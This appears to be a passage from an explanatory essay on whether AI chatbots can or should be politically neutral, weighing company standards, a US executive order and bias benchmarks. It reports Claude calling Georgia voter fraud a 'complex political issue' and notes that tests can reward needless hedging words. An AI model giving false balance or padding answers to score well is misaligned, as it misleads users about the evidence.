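OpenAI states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and the executive order treats neutrality as something a buyer can demand. Supporters of this standard can point out that it is useful even if no model can fully meet it. Scores on Anthropic's test ranged from 66% to 97%, so some models come much closer than others. In Westwood's study, readers from both parties preferred answers they saw as unslanted. A service with hundreds of millions of users also has a strong reason not to push them all in one direction.

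Critics reply that these tests measure closeness to a standard that someone had to choose. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fisher and others for the view that true political neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. Any answer includes some facts and leaves out others, and the political centre differs between countries and changes over time. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

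The executive order criticizes an image model for changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a plain historical error. But it also counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the faults of DEI. Supporters see the order as removing an ideology that developers had added. Critics can answer that researchers and many voters use these concepts, so a model that avoided them would leave out one side of an ongoing debate.

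Another objection to neutrality is that it produces false balance, presenting a claim with weak evidence as a serious rival to one with strong evidence. For example, Claude described voter fraud in Georgia as a "complex political issue". The companies' written standards do not require this. Anthropic wants several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The federal order requires answers to be truthful as well as neutral.

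However, somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and political opponents often disagree about that. The line is also hard to define. The OvertonScore study, for example, counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, a popular falsehood could count as a viewpoint that a good answer should represent. The researchers avoided this by choosing questions about values that facts alone can't settle, but users don't sort their questions this way.

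The tests can also reward false balance. Anthropic's measure of opposing views checks for qualifications such as "however" and "although", which a model could add to a correct statement that needs none. Its even-handedness measure checks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, but on some topics the evidence is much stronger on one side. Removing those topics from the test would solve this, but people would disagree about which topics have one-sided evidence.

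Many political questions contain both a factual part and a value judgment, and treating them separately removes much of the conflict between neutrality and accuracy. A good answer about whether a higher minimum wage would eliminate 8,000 jobs should report the estimate and how certain it is, whichever side that helps. Balance is appropriate on whether the job losses are worth higher pay for 200,000 workers, because that depends on values. The separation helps less when experts disagree about the evidence, or when the choice of which facts to mention already favours one side.
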